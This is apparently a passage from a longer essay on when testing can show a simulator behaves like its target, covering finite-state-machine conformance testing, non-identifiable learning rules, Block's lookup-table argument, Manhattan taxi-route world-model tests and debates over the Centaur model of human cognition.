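Computer scientists have worked out when a finite number of tests can prove that two machines will always behave alike. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It starts locked, and pushing the bar does nothing. A coin unlocks it without any visible response, and the next push lets one person through. Suppose it then locks again.

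An inspector tests a second turnstile with every sequence of up to ten inputs, each a coin or a push, and it always responds correctly. The turnstile might still contain a counter that jams the bar from the eleventh input onwards. Longer tests don't solve this, because the counter could always jam the bar one input after the longest test. As Vaandrager and Melse point out, no finite set of tests can prove equivalence without an assumption about the machine being tested.

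The usual assumption is a limit on the number of internal states, an idea that goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 work on sequential machines. Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, showed how to build a finite set of tests that is sufficient under such a limit. If the second turnstile has at most two states, his method needs only three tests.

| Inputs | Correct responses |
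|---|---|
| push, push | locked, locked |
| coin, coin, push | nothing, nothing, opens |
| coin, push, push | nothing, opens, locked |

The second turnstile stays locked if pushed before a coin is inserted but opens if pushed afterwards, so the coin must change its state. These are its only two states. The tests then try each input in each state, followed by a push to show which state the machine has reached. A machine that passes will respond correctly to every sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

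The method becomes impractical if the machine may have many extra states. For the turnstile, it needs 3 × 2^e tests, where e is the number of extra states the inspector allows for. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) shows that, in general, each extra state multiplies the upper bound on the number of tests by the number of possible inputs. A hidden yes-or-no setting can double the number of states, so four such settings could give the turnstile 32 states instead of two, and the inspector would then need about 3.2 billion tests.

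Vaandrager and Melse instead assume that every hidden state is only a few inputs away from a state the tester already knows how to reach. This assumption allows for far more states, and they prove that two established ways of constructing tests are also complete under it, while three others sometimes are not. But the assumption fails for a machine like a combination lock, which does nothing unusual until someone enters one particular long sequence.

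### Why this doesn't work for people

Nobody knows a useful limit on the number of states a person can be in. Chow relied on human judgement to estimate this limit even for software. If a person's response could depend on whether they remember each of 50 independent facts, there would be more than 10¹⁵ possible states.

Chow's method also requires the tester to return the machine to the same starting state before each test. Experimenters can't do that with people, because people remember earlier swaps. Experimenters could test a new player each time, but the results would then describe a population rather than one person.

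Human behaviour is also noisy, so a single response proves little. If a turnstile fails to open on 1% of pushes, 100 pushes have a 37% chance of revealing no fault. Researchers can't even repeat a test 100 times on a person who is learning from it.

If the test domain is limited to sessions of 100 trials, a difference between the simulator and people that first appears at trial 101 no longer matters. But if a machine either pays or doesn't on each trial, there are still about 10³⁰ possible payoff sequences. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them, so they can make a claim about every sequence only by assuming that similar sequences produce similar behaviour. That assumption would be wrong for a customer who puts up with nine price rises and leaves at the tenth.

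### Different processes, identical choices

Even testing every permitted perturbation might not reveal how people make their choices. Suppose players see after each round what both machines would have paid. Anna applies the usual value-learning rule to each machine:

$$V_A \leftarrow V_A + \alpha\,(r_A - V_A), \qquad V_B \leftarrow V_B + \alpha\,(r_B - V_B).$$

Ben remembers only a single number D, which says how much better A has been than B:

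$$D \leftarrow D + \alpha\,\big((r_A - r_B) - D\big).$$

Subtracting Anna's second equation from her first gives Ben's equation, with D = V_A − V_B. If Anna starts with equal values, Ben starts with D = 0, and both choose A with a probability that depends only on this difference, their choices have the same distribution under every payoff schedule. We therefore can't tell them apart by running longer sessions or adding players or swaps.

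This is called structural non-identifiability. The fitness app had the same problem, but the company could solve it by varying the number of reminders. No payoff schedule can solve it here, so researchers need a new kind of perturbation or a new measurement.

A suitable perturbation is a third machine with an advertised payoff rate of 50%. If A and B have both been paying 80% of the time, Anna will usually stay with them, and if both have been paying 20%, she will usually switch to the new one. Ben's number is close to zero in both cases, so he has no basis for treating them differently. A suitable measurement is to ask the players how often machine A pays, which Anna can estimate and Ben can't.

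New measurements don't always settle whether a simulator works as people do. Centaur's developers reported that fine-tuning on human choices brought the model's internal activity closer to human brain activity. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that models not fine-tuned on the task could also align closely with brain activity. A model and a brain may show related patterns simply because both respond to the same features of the task.

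Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like performance. They propose a score that gives half its weight to whether a model contains the mechanisms described by a chosen psychological theory. The other half covers the range of tasks and how well the model matches people's accuracy, errors and response times. This score makes the claim about mechanism explicit, but if the chosen theory is wrong about how people learn, a model that copies it will get a high score for the wrong mechanism.

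### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block went further in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), arguing that even perfect behaviour in every possible conversation would not prove intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block argued that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

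A similar table could simulate slot-machine players by listing, for every possible history of choices and payoffs, the probability that a person chooses A next. If every entry were right, the table would be functionally equivalent to people within its domain, although it would contain no learning process. Block's argument is therefore an objection to drawing conclusions about the inner process, not to using the table for forecasts.

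One reply is that the table could never exist. Before the 100th trial there are 4⁹⁹ possible histories, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, far more than the number of atoms on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in 2014 that physical limits would restrict a memorising machine to conversations too short to be a serious test. Block had already answered objections about size by saying that his point concerned the concept of intelligence, so the machine only had to be logically possible.

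A real simulator that handles a very large domain can't have stored every case separately in a table, so it must use a more compact method. But that method need not be the one people use, since Ben's single number is even more compact than Anna's two.

Another reply concerns untested inputs. If a machine's builders know the questions in advance, it can pass a few conversations with a table containing only those conversations. If the judge chooses questions freely during the test, the builders have to prepare for everything the judge might ask. Similarly, a simulator with a table of 30 sessions can pass a test on 30 known perturbations, but it would almost certainly fail if researchers drew the 30 perturbations from a very large population after the simulator was finished.

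### Taxi routes and detours

A study of taxi routes shows that a model can perform very well on a task without coherently representing what underlies it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on directions for journeys through Manhattan. Each set of directions gave a start, a destination and the turns between them. The training data included no map. One model learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest when street lengths were slightly altered, and one from random walks through the streets.

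Almost every next turn that the models predicted was legal, but legality is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore designed two tests for an implicit map. The first compares two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. A model with a correct map should accept the same continuations after both. The second compares two routes that lead to different intersections or have different destinations, and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are valid after only one of them.

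They also forced the models to take random detours. At each turn, they replaced the model's choice with another legal turn with a fixed probability, and the model had to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Same place treated alike | Differences recognised | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
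| Shortest, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Detours are the kind of perturbation this method relies on, because they take the model to places its own routes would have avoided. Without detours, the model trained on shortest routes appeared to navigate very well, and 97% of its routes were the shortest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only 69% of its routes were valid.

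The model trained on random walks coped much better, although it treated routes to the same place alike only half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from its routes, they found streets with impossible directions. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's mistakes. A model can therefore be fairly robust without a coherent map if its training covers enough unusual situations.

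*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a later test of how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. Models trained on the board game Othello tended to treat positions alike if they had the same legal next moves, even when the full boards differed. Models trained on planetary orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics to new physics problems. Models that did better on this test also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules. All of these models were specialised, so the results don't show what the large language models of late 2026 have learned.

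The map tests are hard to apply to simulators of people because nobody has the true map of a person's states. Researchers can still look for different histories after which people behave alike, though they would first need human data to establish that people do. For example, if real customers behave the same whether they gave their name or order number first, simulated customers should too.

### Does prediction explain behaviour?

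Cipresso makes the strongest claim for perturbation tests. He writes that success on unseen perturbations is stronger evidence that a model has captured the mechanisms behind behaviour than a good fit is. This is reasonable, since new perturbations can rule out models that fit the old data equally well. But he also writes that success "ensures" that a model captures those mechanisms. This contradicts his own discussion of models that no permitted perturbation can separate, because if one of them passes, they all do, even if their mechanisms differ.

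Centaur's developers claim more modestly that their model has "tremendous potential for guiding the development of cognitive theories". In their 2025 paper, for example, they started with a simple strategy that people might use to choose between two products. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy didn't, and used these to revise the strategy until it fitted about as well as Centaur. They used Centaur to find where their explanation of people's choices was incomplete, but the explanation itself was the revised strategy.

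Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur has not been severely tested and lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. Bowers told *Science* magazine that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people manage about seven. This is a failure of behaviour, so a perturbation test that lengthened the list would detect it. But Bowers and colleagues also argue that Centaur would not explain cognition even if it behaved like a person under such changes, because predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it.

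In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition must specify which mechanisms produce behaviour and must rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall simply because time passes, or people to remember longer lists better than shorter ones. They believe Centaur could learn to reproduce such patterns if its training data contained them. They also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur's predictions had been poor. The fault might lie in the data, the fine-tuning or the network's design, none of which is a claim about the mind.

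This is a good argument against treating Centaur itself as a theory, but Centaur's predictions are still relevant to theories. If a flexible model predicts people's behaviour in a new experiment much better than a theory does, the theory is probably missing something, and researchers can find out what.

Namazova and colleagues distinguish simulating behaviour from explaining it. They compare a useful simulator to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A simulator can likewise be valuable if it reliably behaves like people, even if nobody understands why. A cognitive model should explain behaviour, but it also has to reproduce it, because an explanation that generates the wrong behaviour has limited scientific value. They argue that Centaur's free-running simulations don't yet meet the standard for either purpose.

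### When the inner process matters

A simulator's inner process hardly matters for forecasts within a well-tested domain. A casino that will only offer machines A and B can use either Anna's rule or Ben's, since both predict the same choices. If it plans to add a third machine, one rule could give the right forecast and the other the wrong one, even though both did equally well on every earlier test.

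The process therefore matters most when people have to rely on a simulator outside the domain where it was tested. Orr and colleagues recommend using Centaur where mistakes aren't critical, or where conditions are stable and predictions don't depend much on extrapolation. By that standard, Centaur would suit a company choosing between two reminders similar to those it has already tested, but not a government planning for the first weeks of an unfamiliar epidemic.

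Optimisation can unintentionally take a simulator outside its tested domain. Suppose a company generates 10,000 sales messages and sends customers the one that simulated customers like best. The winner may be a strange message that exploits a flaw in the simulator rather than one that works on people. Testing the simulator on a random sample of ordinary messages would be unlikely to reveal this flaw, so the company should test the winning message on people before using it widely.

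Evidence about the process can help a team decide where to extrapolate. If players can report how often each machine pays, and their reports predict their choices when a third machine appears, the casino has some reason to trust a model like Anna's when a fourth is added. But other processes may determine what people do in new conditions. Players who accurately track the value of every machine may still get bored and leave, and a model of how they learn payoffs can't predict when they will.
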